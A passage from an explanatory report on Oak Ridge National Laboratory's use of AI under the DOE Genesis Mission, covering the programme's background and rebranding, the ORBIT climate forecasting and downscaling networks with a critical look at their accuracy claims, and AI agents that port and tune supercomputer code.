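# Oak Ridge National Laboratory's use of AI under the Genesis Mission

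## What Oak Ridge described in October 2026 and the programme behind it

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), in Tennessee, began in 1943 as part of the wartime project to build an atomic bomb. It is now one of the 17 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE) and runs some of the fastest supercomputers in the world. It also has a leading part in the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme that the US government launched in November 2025 to speed up research with artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2026 the laboratory said it uses AI under the programme to make supercomputer applications run faster, support climate modelling and energy planning, and help scientists propose and test hypotheses.

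Some of these uses are easier to judge than others. When an AI system rewrites a program, engineers can run both versions, check that the answers agree and measure the time saved. A climate or energy forecast takes longer to assess, but scientists can compare it with, for example, actual electricity demand or the output of a slower program that they understand better. Someone has to test a hypothesis by experiment, and even a confirmed one may be something specialists already took for granted. Success at speeding up code is therefore only weak evidence that AI can produce useful hypotheses.

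ORNL tends to present its uses of AI as parts of one change. By May 2026 it was writing about putting AI "directly into scientific workflows" and moving beyond data analysis toward automated science, in which AI systems guide experiments, modelling and decisions. Its examples were quantum materials, nuclear energy and cybersecurity. It expected the change to "greatly reduce time to solution" but gave no figure. It was just as general about energy, saying that AI and the Frontier supercomputer together speed up research on generation, distribution, storage and security. ORNL was describing its own work, partly to recruit staff, so these statements are better evidence of its aims than of how well the work is going.

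### Frontier and the basic terms

Frontier has been ORNL's main supercomputer since 2022. It has 37,632 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many small calculations at once, according to the ORNL Review's *Turning AI into something we can trust* (2025). It was the first machine to pass one exaflop, which is a billion billion calculations a second. Its predecessor, Summit, also ran on GPUs, and both machines entered the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in first place. GPUs suit the training of neural networks as well as the older work of solving physical equations, so ORNL could take up large-scale AI on machines it already had. The laboratory allots time on them in node-hours. A node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer, and a node-hour is the use of one node for one hour.

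Most of that time has traditionally gone to simulations, which are programs that use equations to compute how a physical system behaves. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into cells, calculates how wind, heat and moisture in each cell will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it has covered years or decades. Scientists can get finer detail by halving the width of the cells in both horizontal directions, but this quadruples the number of cells and usually requires halving the time step as well, so the run needs about eight times as much computation.

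A surrogate model is a neural network (a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers are set by training on examples) that imitates a slow simulation with far less computation. Engineers who have simulated the floods from several thousand storms can train a network on those pairs of storm and flood, then estimate the flood from a new storm in seconds. But the network reproduces any errors in the simulation, and its estimates become less reliable the more a storm differs from those in the training set.

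A foundation model is broader, because its makers train it on a large and varied body of data, and they or others then adapt it to many tasks. *Protein design on demand* (2024), published by the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), the part of ORNL that houses Frontier, describes an example. Arvind Ramanathan of Argonne National Laboratory and colleagues trained a language model on proteins, using Frontier and four other supercomputers. They used the model to identify synthetic versions of the enzyme malate dehydrogenase that keep the natural enzyme's critical structure and key binding areas. The scientists hope that the same approach can eventually be used to design antibodies, vaccines and cancer treatments.

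An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps using tools such as code, databases or instruments. An agent asked to find a better battery electrolyte might search a database of known compounds, write and run a simulation of the most promising ones, read the results and pick the next candidates.

In a closed loop, each result is analysed immediately, and the analysis determines the next step. An automated laboratory can bake a sample, measure it and set the oven for the next one overnight, without staff present.

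The terms overlap in practice. An agent can run a closed loop and use a surrogate model within it to choose which of a thousand possible samples to put in the oven. Each layer also adds its own errors, and a mistake in the surrogate will lead the agent to choose the wrong samples until a real measurement corrects it.

### Why the DOE writes "Super Intelligence"

Since the autumn of 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) has written "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI. The department's *What is Super Intelligence?* defines the term very broadly to include "machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations, or decisions". This covers surrogate models for floods, chatbots and programs that forecast electricity demand. The DOE's term does not imply a system that far surpasses people, which is what AI researchers generally mean by "superintelligence".

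The Department of Energy's pages suggest that it changed its wording from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" between 18 September and 8 October 2026. On 22 July, the headline of *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) still included "AI-Driven Scientific Discovery". The programme's overview page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), still used "AI" throughout after a revision on 18 September. By 8 October, the new wording had appeared in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

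President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on 29 September 2026. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the new term became the federal government's preferred one in official documents and communications. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page that the agency has since revised, gives the order's number as 14434 and notes that NASA is also updating its communications.

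Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order requires agencies to use "super intelligence" (SI) in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts old rules, contracts and grants. The legal meaning does not change, because the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. The White House said it changed the name because the old one implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. A week before the order, Trump argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and "super" won 65% of more than 50,000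 votes.

None of these reasons involves a change in the technology, so a DOE page about SI and an older one about AI can describe the same project. The changeover is also incomplete. The DOE's page of definitions still refers to the "global AI race", and ORNL's home page uses both terms.

### The Genesis Mission

The programme is based on an earlier order, which Trump signed on 24 November 2025 and the Federal Register published four days later as *Executive Order No. 14363. Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Its opening section, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, gives a race for global dominance in AI as the motive. The order addresses its practical instructions to the Secretary of Energy. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the secretary is to bring the national laboratories' researchers, computers and data into "one cooperative system for research", and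 the DOE is to build a closed-loop platform for AI experimentation on its existing supercomputers and data.

Work on hypotheses, the third of ORNL's uses of AI and the hardest to judge, was part of the plan from the programme's founding order. Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, quotes the order's passage on using federal scientific data to train foundation models and to "create AI agents to test new hypotheses".

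Darío Gil, the DOE's under secretary for science, directs the programme. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reported in June that the programme's headline aim is to double the productivity and impact of US research and development over ten years, which works out at growth of about 7% a year. It may be hard to tell whether this has happened, because research productivity has no agreed unit. Papers and patents are easy to count but also to inflate, and the value of a discovery may take decades to show.

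The DOE has a second and more dramatic promise. On its page about SI the Department of Energy undertakes to shrink "discovery cycles from years to months". A cycle that falls from two years to two months is twelve times as fast, which sounds like far more than a doubling. The two figures fit together once one asks how much of the work gets faster. Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

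1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *s* at 12, research as a whole doubles in speed only if *p* is about 0.55, which means the part that AI makes twelve times as fast would have to account for more than half of all research time. Even if AI cut the time for that part to zero, it would still have to account for half of the original total.

The same arithmetic applies to ORNL's three uses. If a project spends a tenth of its time waiting for simulations, faster code can shorten the project by at most a tenth. This is a reason to work on several stages at once, as the Genesis Mission does, and to be cautious about any single large speed-up. But the formula applies only if scientists keep doing the same work. If a simulation took a hundredth of the machine time, they might investigate questions that they would never have used the machine for before.

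In February 2026, the DOE named 26 national science and technology challenges to give the programme concrete targets. According to *Genesis Mission*, a set of slides from Idaho National Laboratory (Myshatyn, 2026), each was chosen because it could bring Americans measurable benefits and could advance faster with the programme's AI, facilities and partnerships. The slides also list technical advances that the challenges are to draw on. Two of these, AI that develops code and AI for planning and operating the power grid, correspond closely to what ORNL described in October. Others include microelectronics design, quantum algorithms, combustion and nuclear security.

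The Department of Energy groups the challenges under the themes of energy, nuclear science, national security, advanced technology and health. Climate is not one of the programme's declared themes, but ORNL's description includes climate modelling and pairs it with energy planning. The pairing is practical, because people who plan dams, power lines and cooling systems need to know what weather to expect.

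By October 2026 the first year's portfolio had reached 297 projects, of which ORNL leads nine and contributes to 32 more.

### The platform and the American Science Cloud

The Department of Energy is building the American Science and Security Platform for all these projects to share. The department's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes it as a single system for discovery that joins supercomputers, experimental facilities, data and production capabilities. At present, a scientist who takes measurements at one laboratory and wants to analyse them on a supercomputer at another generally needs separate accounts and separate grants of time, has to move the data, and then waits in a queue. A closed-loop experiment cannot work this way, because its next step depends on an answer that has to arrive while the sample is still in the instrument.

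The Department of Energy has organised the laboratories' contribution around five teams:

- The data team turns the department's scientific data into secure, connected resources that other groups can use.
- The infrastructure team links computing, cloud technology and research facilities.
- The models team supplies AI models and tools, which are meant to develop hypotheses, run simulations and carry out experiments.
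- The National Challenges team applies AI to the 26 challenges.
- The public-private partnerships team connects government resources with companies and universities.

The department calls the models team's products "active collaborators". That is a strong ambition, since a collaborator ordinarily has some judgement about which questions are worth asking. Running simulations and executing experiments are more modest skills, and an AI system could be very good at both without proposing anything of interest.

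The programme also has partners outside the laboratories. In June 2026 the department listed more than 60 partner organisations. They include the chipmakers AMD and NVIDIA; OpenAI, Google and xAI, which develop large models; Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs automated laboratories; and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that serves ORNL's region. A wider Genesis Mission Consortium is to have working groups on AI models, data standards, computing, and robotics.

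ORNL's largest role in the shared infrastructure is in the American Science Cloud, the DOE system that links the laboratories' computers, data and instruments. The platform is the whole collection of these resources, and the cloud is the environment through which people and agents are meant to reach them. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* describes the platform as a combination of datasets, AI models, supercomputers and autonomous laboratories, to be integrated into a cloud that the DOE had yet to build. ORNL's *The Genesis Mission* calls the cloud the "cornerstone" of the programme and presents it alongside ORNL's work on autonomous laboratories and two machines: Lux, which came into service in 2026, and Discovery, which is due in 2028.

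Gina Tourassi of ORNL leads development of the cloud. GovCIO Media & Research reported in *Oak Ridge National Lab Advances AI Infrastructure for Genesis Mission* that she described both cultural and technical barriers at a conference in Washington in 2026. The laboratories have long run their own facilities under their own rules, and Tourassi spoke of researchers adopting a "One DOE" outlook. She expected the shared system to allow experiments that adjust in real time, models that adapt as data arrives, and data that researchers can exchange without converting it first.

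The Department of Energy's March presentation, *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026), lists ORNL's computing facility among the first infrastructure partners. The others are the computing centres at Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and a data facility that Berkeley shares with the Jefferson laboratory in Virginia. The Energy Sciences Network, which carries the DOE's research data between sites, connects the partners. Argonne was developing inference services, which run trained models so that scientists or agents can query them on demand.

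According to the presentation, the goal is to "make complex infrastructure simple for users" and to support complicated work by agents. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Gil has since described a larger ambition, an "Internet of Science". Like the internet, such a network brings security risks. A stolen password for a system that spans the laboratories could expose many facilities instead of one, and an agent with valid credentials can act faster than a person can check. In March, experts from across the department were still drafting the plan for cybersecurity and for deciding who may use the system.

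## Climate models trained on Oak Ridge's supercomputers, 2022 to 2026

Scientists run both simulations and neural networks as climate models on ORNL's machines. The networks are trained on weather records or on the output of simulations, and they are appealing in large part because simulations take so much computing time.

### The cost of a simulation

Halving the width of a climate simulation's cells requires about eight times as much computation, partly because narrower cells need shorter time steps. Each step must be short enough that a gust or pressure wave crosses no more than about one cell. Otherwise, small errors can grow until the run crashes.

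If the grid cells are Δ kilometres wide, the number of cells grows as 1/Δ² and the number of time steps as 1/Δ, so the total work grows as 1/Δ³. Shrinking the cells from 100 km to 3.25 km multiplies the work by about 29,000, even with the same number of vertical layers.

Clouds are a major reason to want narrow cells. The rising air in a thunderstorm may be only a few kilometres across, so a model with 100 km cells cannot represent it directly. Modellers instead use a parameterization, a formula that estimates the combined effect of the storms from the average conditions in the cell. The Department of Energy (DOE) describes these formulas as uncertain and often imperfect. According to the Exascale Computing Project's *ECP Advances the Science of Atmospheric Convection Modeling*, representing clouds directly typically requires cells 1 to 3 km wide, but the DOE's climate model usually runs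 with cells of 25 to 100 km so that it can simulate more than five years in a day.

As a compromise between detail and speed, scientists in the Exascale Computing Project, which prepared DOE software for machines like Frontier, put a small cloud model with 1 km boxes inside each 25 km cell and kept the rest of the climate model at 25 km. This and better use of GPUs raised the speed from 0.011 to 5 simulated years a day.

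### Ten simulated years on Frontier

The DOE's climate model is the Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM). Its most detailed atmosphere model, SCREAM (Simple Cloud Resolving E3SM Atmosphere Model), computes the air currents in large storms directly instead of using a formula for them. SCREAM divides the atmosphere into 128 layers of cells 3.25 km wide, or about 6 billion cells with 16 variables in each.

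The SCREAM project began in 2018 to rewrite existing code that predated GPUs. E3SM developers had ten days to test the new model on Frontier before the machine opened to general users, and the atmosphere ran at more than one simulated year a day. According to E3SM, the model's record was 1.26 simulated years a day on 8,192 nodes, most of the machine. The model won the 2023 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, a supercomputing award.

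That is about 156,000 node-hours for each simulated year. Simulating a century would occupy those 8,192 nodes for 79 days, and climate scientists want many such runs to compare emission scenarios and to distinguish trends from chance variation.

The longest run so far covers ten years. The E3SM team finished it in April 2025 on 2,048 nodes, averaging 0.34 simulated years a day (E3SM, *EAMxx Decadal Run*, 2025). At that speed the computing should take about a month, but the run took ten months. Peter Caldwell, who leads E3SM, puts it at eight months in his slides, *E3SM's Push to High Resolution* (2025), which include a chart of the failures. He attributes the delay to repeated node failures, machine updates that broke the code, and time spent waiting in the queue, none of which faster code would have fixed.

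The scientific results are mixed. E3SM's *Modeling at Exascale* (2025) reports that in four earlier 40-day runs, the simulated balance between incoming and outgoing radiation stayed within 1.2 watts per square metre of satellite measurements. That is good for a model with little tuning, but the error is about as large as the real imbalance that is warming the planet. The same runs also had winds too strong near the ground and air too dry over much of the tropics.

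Benjamin Hillman of Sandia National Laboratories presented the ten-year run, which used 3 km cells, at the workshop *High and Ultra-high Resolution Modeling of the Earth System* in April 2026. He wrote in the programme abstract that extreme rainfall improved but many large-scale errors were comparable to those of ordinary climate models. The simulated Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pulse of tropical rain that moves slowly eastward around the globe, was too weak.

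At the same workshop, Caldwell said that the next version of E3SM, which the team plans to release in 2028, should run at about 10 km by default. By the cube rule, this takes about 1/29 of the computing time SCREAM needs, and the team needs that reduction because testing and tuning a model takes many runs. SCREAM's grid is also no longer the finest for a global model. *SD3* (2026), a paper on a rival Chinese model, reports that the ICON model has run at 1.25 km on the JUPITER supercomputer and reached 145.7 simulated days per day of running.

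### What a neural network can replace

The most ambitious option is to have a neural network produce the whole forecast. The network takes a map of the current weather and outputs a map for a later time. It can predict the weather days ahead in one pass because it does not have to simulate air moving from cell to cell in short time steps.

A network can also replace a single parameterization, such as the formula for thunderstorms, inside an otherwise ordinary simulation. The simulation still uses equations to calculate how heat and water move around the globe, which limits how far a bad estimate from the network can throw off the results. But each estimate feeds into the simulation's next step, so small errors can build up over a long run.

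The third option is downscaling, which means turning a coarse map into a fine one. A global model might give one rainfall figure for an area that includes a mountain, its dry side and a city, when a planner needs a figure for each. Scientists can run a detailed regional simulation inside the coarse one, but this takes a lot of computing. They can also use a statistical rule or a network trained on past pairs of coarse and fine maps. E3SM's *Best Paper Award at SC25* (2026) notes the basic difficulty that many different fine maps fit the same coarse one, so the network's output is a likely map that may be wrong.

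Some groups combine these methods. *HiRO-ACE* (2025), from the research institute Ai2, presents a network that imitates a 3 km global simulation and another that adds fine detail. *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026), by Guan and colleagues, adds downscaling to a small, fast imitation of a climate model. Caldwell called this kind of imitation a "promising but challenging" way to get many long kilometre-scale runs. Each such network still has to learn from at least one simulation that requires a lot of computing time.

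### ORBIT, the 2024 forecasting network

ORNL's Xiao Wang led the work on two large networks. The earlier one, ORBIT, forecasts weather up to 30 days ahead. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*ORBIT*, 2024) first trained it on the output of ten climate models from CMIP6, an international project that compares such models. The output provided about 1.2 million snapshots of up to 91 variables, six hours apart, on a grid with cells about 156 km wide at the equator. Because the snapshots are simulated, the network also learned the ten models' mistakes. The team then trained it further on data from 1979 to 2018 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a weather model.

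The team built versions of the network with between 115 million and 113 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, 113 billion parameters take up 226 gigabytes, but one of Frontier's GPUs has 64 gigabytes of memory, so the team had to split the network across several GPUs.

Most of the arithmetic in each layer consists of multiplying an input *x* by one table of parameters, *A*, and then by another, *B*. The team cut *A* into blocks of columns and *B* into matching blocks of rows, because

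*xAB* = *xA*₁*B*₁ + *xA*₂*B*₂ + … + *xA*ₖ*B*ₖ.

Different groups of GPUs can each compute one term and then add the results, so no GPU has to gather the whole network. On 512 GPUs, this method could fit a model with 143 billion parameters, compared with 20 billion and 73 billion for two standard methods. The team also divided the work to suit Frontier's wiring. GPUs that had to exchange results constantly sat in the same node, while distant parts of the machine worked on different snapshots and exchanged results once per batch.

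The largest tests used 49,152 GPUs. Frontier is usually said to have 37,632, but each of those cards contains two processors, which the ORBIT team counted separately. The 113-billion-parameter version reached 0.68 exaflops, and the 10-billion-parameter version reached 1.6. These speeds are not comparable with Frontier's Top500 score because they were measured using 16-bit numbers, while the Top500 uses 64-bit numbers. The largest version took 0.8 hours to make one pass through all 1.2 million snapshots.

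The accuracy results come from the smallest version, which the team tested on the weather of 2020. They scored how closely its predicted departures from normal weather matched the real ones, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a forecast of normal weather. At one day ahead, it scored about the same as the European weather centre's simulation and two other networks, ClimaX and FourCastNet. It scored up to 52% higher than the European simulation at 14 days and up to 9% higher than ClimaX at 30 days.

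The 52% gain is less impressive than it sounds because forecasts two weeks ahead have low scores, so a modest improvement can be a large percentage. Networks trained to minimise squared error also tend to produce smooth maps, which often score better than a sharp map with the storm in the wrong place. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's announcement, *Fine-Tuning Forecasts* (2024), described "pinpoint" forecasts weeks in advance, which is hard to reconcile with grid cells 156 km wide.

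The argument for the larger versions is that they learn from fewer examples. In further training for 30-day forecasts, the 10-billion-parameter version needed about 32,800 examples to score about as well as the smallest version did with 76,000. This is useful where records are short, but it does not show that the larger version forecasts better.

### ORBIT-2 and the claim of 99% accuracy

ORBIT-2 turns coarse climate maps into finer ones, a task called downscaling. In *ORBIT-2*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained the model on pairs of coarse and fine maps, with cells in the fine map a quarter as wide as those in the coarse map. The global pairs came from ERA5 for 1980 to 2020, and the US pairs came from two sets of weather observations, PRISM and DAYMET. The team made the pairs by regridding these public datasets, according to the record of the *ORBIT-2 Dataset for Scaling Exascale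 Vision Foundation Models*.

Fine maps are difficult for this type of network because it divides a map into patches and compares every patch with every other, which takes about *N*² comparisons for *N* patches. ORBIT-2 cuts the map into *T* tiles and compares patches only within each tile, which reduces the number to about *N*²/*T*. For example, 10,000 patches need 100 million comparisons on an undivided map but only 1 million on a map with 100 tiles. The method works because the fine detail of rainfall depends almost entirely on nearby conditions. Each tile also includes a strip of its neighbours so the edges do not show when the program joins the results.

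The first version of the *ORBIT-2* paper reported 1.8 exaflops on 32,768 GPUs. By the time of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's later code record, the team had reached 4.1 exaflops on 65,536 GPUs with a 10-billion-parameter network. *ORBIT-2* won the Best Paper Award at SC25, the main supercomputing conference, in November 2025.

ORNL has publicised the accuracy as much as the speed. In the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Training on Frontier Delivers Faster, More Precise AI Weather Forecasts* (2025), Xiao Wang said that the network gives results in milliseconds "at close to 99 percent accuracy" and can show variations "from house to house". The paper supports a narrower claim. Its scores of 0.98 to 0.99 are values of R², which measures how much of the variation in the observations the network's maps account for. It is not the share of forecasts that come true. Two versions of the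 network show the difference in their results for daily minimum temperature over the United States:

| Version | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 million parameters | 0.991 | 3.8 °C |
| 126 million parameters | 0.999 | 0.5 °C |

Both would count as 99% accurate, but a grid operator preparing for a freeze could do little with an error of nearly 4 °C.

The test was also easier than forecasting. The input included a coarse version of the same DAYMET observations that the network had to reproduce at 7 km, so part of its task was to add detail to data it already had. In a harder test, the team applied the network to global rainfall without further training and compared the result with NASA satellite data. R² fell to 0.90, which is still good. The rainfall errors are measured on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to errors of many millimetres in the heaviest downpours.

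The paper gives these accuracy figures only for the two small versions, not for the versions with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters that reached the record speeds. Accuracy was tested at resolutions no finer than 7 km. The 0.9 km that ORNL advertises is the resolution of the finest global map the system could process, and even a cell that size can contain hundreds of houses.

A forecast for a particular place needs ORBIT to predict the weather and ORBIT-2 to add the detail. Any error in ORBIT's prediction carries over into ORBIT-2's output, so it is hard to judge from ORBIT-2's scores how good the combined forecast would be. In February 2026 the team was working to add ORBIT-2 to NVIDIA's Earth-2 weather software. It also planned to improve the estimates of uncertainty and extend the work to E3SM's land model.

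### Soil

The gap in scale is even wider below ground. Microbes break down dead plants in pores much less than a millimetre across, releasing carbon dioxide and nutrients, while the cells of a land model are kilometres wide. *Kilometer-Scale E3SM Land Model Simulation over North America* (Wang and Mohror, 2025) describes a run on up to 100,800 processor cores that was 300 times larger than any before it. Even with kilometre-scale cells, the model represents the microbes' activity with a formula.

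Soil carbon also changes slowly, so a land model may have to simulate centuries before its carbon stores stabilize and the experiment can begin. Caldwell's slides describe AI methods for shortening this stage as "critical" to high-resolution modelling.

In July 2026 the DOE chose ORNL to lead a Genesis Mission project, under Benjamin Sulman, on modelling soil processes with AI. ORNL's *Department of Energy selects ORNL to lead nine Genesis Mission projects* describes the aim as better understanding underground biogeochemical cycles, the movement of elements between soil, water and living things. ORNL's *AI-driven projects for national scientific challenges* links these cycles to the supply of critical minerals and does not mention climate, but the research is relevant to climate because soils hold more carbon than the atmosphere does. ORNL has so far announced only the project's aims. A convincing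 result would be a model that correctly predicts measurements from sites it was not trained on. Two members of the ORBIT-2 team, Dan Lu and Dali Wang, lead separate projects on groundwater and rivers.

### Climates outside the training data

The main objection to these networks is that the patterns they learn from twentieth-century weather may not apply in a hotter world, unlike the physical law that sets how much water vapour warm air can hold.

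Wang, Yadav and Ganguly (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive Climate Downscaling Under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested this with a different downscaling network. They trained it on daily US temperatures from 1951 to 2005 and applied it to a high-emissions scenario up to 2099. Because there are no observations of future temperatures, they measured its error against a detailed regional simulation. In the main test, the network's typical error rose from 2.13 °C for 2006–2040 to 2.24 °C for 2071–2099. The error of a standard statistical method rose more, from 2.47 °C to 2.85 °C.

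The network did not break down, probably in part because it only adds corrections to a smoothed version of the coarse map, which already contains the warming. But it made the hottest days too cool, which matter most for heatwave planning and peak electricity demand.

The researchers then added coarse maps of the future to the network's training data, without the matching fine ones, and trained it to rely less on features that differ between past and future. This cut the mean squared error for the end of the century by about 12%, but the network still underestimated temperatures on the hottest days.

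ORBIT-2 also adds its corrections to an enlarged copy of the coarse map, so it may remain similarly accurate. This is an inference from its design, since the published accuracy tests cover past years.

Past warming also provides evidence. In *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the weather network Aurora on data from 1959–1968 and ran it through the weather of 1969–2022 in order. When they left the network unchanged, its errors in air temperature near the ground were larger in periods that differed more from the early climate. When they let it correct itself after each forecast using the observed weather, its accuracy became steadier. A weather service could do this every day, but the method can't help with a projection for 2080 because there are no observations yet to correct it with.

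Modellers can reply that simulations have a version of the same problem, because people tune the parameterizations to today's climate. When the SCREAM team warmed the sea surface by 4 °C, the effect of clouds on warming was very strong at 3 km resolution and weaker at 12 km, according to Caldwell's slides. Modellers have not been able to settle from equations alone how clouds will respond. They can also train networks on simulations of warmer climates, to give them examples of the conditions they will face. The networks could then be no more reliable about warming than the simulations.

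Conservation of energy and water has been tested less. If a 28 km cell has 10 mm of rain, the sixteen 7 km cells inside it should also average 10 mm. If they average 10.5 mm, the fine map has 5% more water there than the coarse one. ORBIT-2's training objective penalises squared errors and abrupt differences between neighbouring cells, but it does not require these totals to match. Wang and colleagues argue that adding corrections to an enlarged coarse map makes the results more physically plausible, though this does not guarantee conservation. Their accuracy measures compare the maps' values and visual structure, not their total water.

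A mismatch between the rainfall totals in the coarse and fine maps may be a correction, because the coarse map may have had the wrong amount of rain. An error in a single map may not matter much, but it would accumulate for a reservoir manager who adds up a season of rainfall, or in a network that uses each of its forecasts as the input for the next. ORNL could check for mismatches by comparing the two totals, using the dataset it has already released.

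## AI that writes and tunes supercomputer code, 2023 to 2026

Modellers can also save computing time by making the program run faster, without replacing any equations. The SCREAM team did this by hand when it rewrote its code for GPUs. Since 2023, computer scientists at ORNL have been testing whether large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can take over some of this work.

### Why supercomputer programs need tuning

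A program written for an ordinary processor gains almost nothing from a machine like Frontier until someone divides its work among thousands of GPUs. The pieces have to be about equal, because a GPU that finishes early waits for the slowest one. The GPUs also have to exchange results as they run.

Moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic. AXPY, one of the simplest routines in scientific computing, multiplies every number in a list *x* by a constant and adds the result to the matching number in a list *y*. For each pair, the GPU does two operations but has to read two numbers from memory and write one back. A modern GPU can do dozens of operations in the time it takes to move one number, so it spends nearly all of AXPY waiting for data, and faster arithmetic would not help. To save time, a programmer might merge AXPY with the next step of the calculation, so that the GPU uses each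 number twice before sending it back to memory. Moving data between nodes takes even longer than moving it between a GPU and its memory.

Each chipmaker also has its own programming system. NVIDIA's is CUDA and AMD's is HIP, so programs written in CUDA for Summit's NVIDIA chips needed changes before they could run on Frontier, which uses AMD chips. Systems such as Kokkos, OpenMP and SYCL let programmers write one version for several makers' chips, but someone still has to rewrite the old code to use them. *More with Less* (Shen, Xu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that reworking code by hand costs more than $11 million per 100,000 lines.

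Adapting a program to run on GPUs can be worth the effort. *Performance-portable GPU acceleration of the hybrid particle-in-cell code dHybridR* (2026) describes a plasma program that ran on up to 49,152 GPU accelerators on Frontier, and on the same number on Argonne's Aurora, which has Intel chips. The program ran 14 to 32 times as fast on a full node with its GPUs as with its CPUs alone, and used about 90% less energy for the same work.

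### The tuning cycle

An AI system that tunes code goes through much the same steps as a human programmer:

1. Run the program with a profiler, a tool that records how long each part takes.
2. Pick out a slow kernel, which is a small routine that does a large share of the computing.
3. Ask a language model to propose a change to the kernel.
4. Compile the new version, and return any error messages to the model for another attempt.
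5. Run the new version and time it.
6. Compare its answer with the old version's.
7. Keep the change if the answer is right and the program is faster. Otherwise, discard it and try something else.

An agent can repeat the cycle many times without help. *From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos* (2025) describes a system with separate agents to translate, build, run, test and optimise kernels written in Fortran, a 1950s language still common in science. Dividing the work may help. In *Astra* (2025), a team of specialised agents worked on three kernels from software that runs language models and made them 1.32 times as fast on average, while a single agent made them 1.08 times as fast.

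In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) used a language model to write GPU versions of two functions from Geant4, a program that physicists use to simulate particles passing through detectors. When a proposal failed, their system recorded the reason and blocked later proposals that made the same error. With this record, 90% of proposals passed the required checks, compared with 55% without it. The model calls for the main experiment cost less than $10.

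Amdahl's law shows which kernels are worth the trouble. Suppose that a kernel takes 60% of a ten-hour run and becomes three times as fast. Its six hours shrink to two, the other four hours stay as they were, and the whole program speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/3) ≈ 1.67.

Even if the kernel took no time at all, the run would still last four hours, so optimizing this kernel could make the run at most 2.5 times faster. The same threefold speedup to a kernel that takes 5% of the run would save only 20 minutes.

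One Geant4 function calculates how a photon scatters off an electron. The AI-written version handled 14.9% more inputs per second on the GPU than Celeritas, a version written by human experts. But the GPU's work took only about a fifth of the total time, and moving data took much of the rest. Jha and colleagues found that the AI-written version was about 3% faster overall, as Amdahl's law predicts.

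### Checking the answer

The old and new versions of a scientific program often give slightly different results even when both are right, because computers round every result and the order of the operations affects the rounding. Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. It gives 0 for (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but it gives 1 for (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1. A GPU that adds up a million numbers splits them into groups and works on many groups at once, so its total can differ slightly from an ordinary processor's, or even between two runs of the same program.

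Programmers therefore accept answers that agree within a tolerance, such as one part in a billion. They can reject correct code if the tolerance is too tight, or miss a mistake if it is too loose. For some programs, no tolerance on the final answer works. Small differences between two runs of a weather simulation grow until the storms are in different places, so after a simulated month even a correct change to the code would look like an error.

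A good way around this is to test each kernel separately, starting from the same data. Hanawa (2026), in *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code*, used an AI agent to do this for CReSS, a weather program written in Fortran. The agent saved data from a real typhoon simulation, ran the GPU version of each kernel on it, and compared the output number by number with the original's. It tested 162 kernels and found discrepancies in five.

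Some of these came from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which leaves mostly rounding error. Others came from thresholds. For example, if a program forms cloud only above a certain humidity, a change in the sixteenth digit can determine whether a cell has a cloud. Neither version is clearly wrong in such a case, so someone who knows the science has to decide whether the difference matters. Jha and colleagues' system replaced some slow power calculations with multiplication, but avoided one such problem by keeping the original method wherever rounding could have changed a decision in the code.

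Shen and colleagues point out that a program may compile, run and give the right result while doing all its work on the CPU and none on the GPU. In *ORB5X* (2026), the developers of a plasma code kept an agent's change only if agreement with the Fortran original stayed the same or improved. They also ran each stable version again on a GPU to expose memory and timing errors that a CPU would not reveal.

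Mathematical proof can establish some facts about code that test runs cannot. Jha and colleagues used the proof-checking language Lean to confirm that their GPU code handles every input exactly once. But they did not prove that the old and new programs are equivalent, which would be much harder.

### ORNL's first tests

ORNL's research on AI-written code began with small kernels and simple prompts. *Evaluation of OpenAI Codex for HPC Parallel Programming Models Kernel Generation* (Godoy, Valero-Lara and colleagues, April 2023) tested GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that then used OpenAI's Codex model. The test covered six standard kernels, from AXPY to the conjugate gradient method, which solves large systems of equations by repeatedly improving a guess. The prompts named only the kernel and the programming system, sometimes with an extra keyword.

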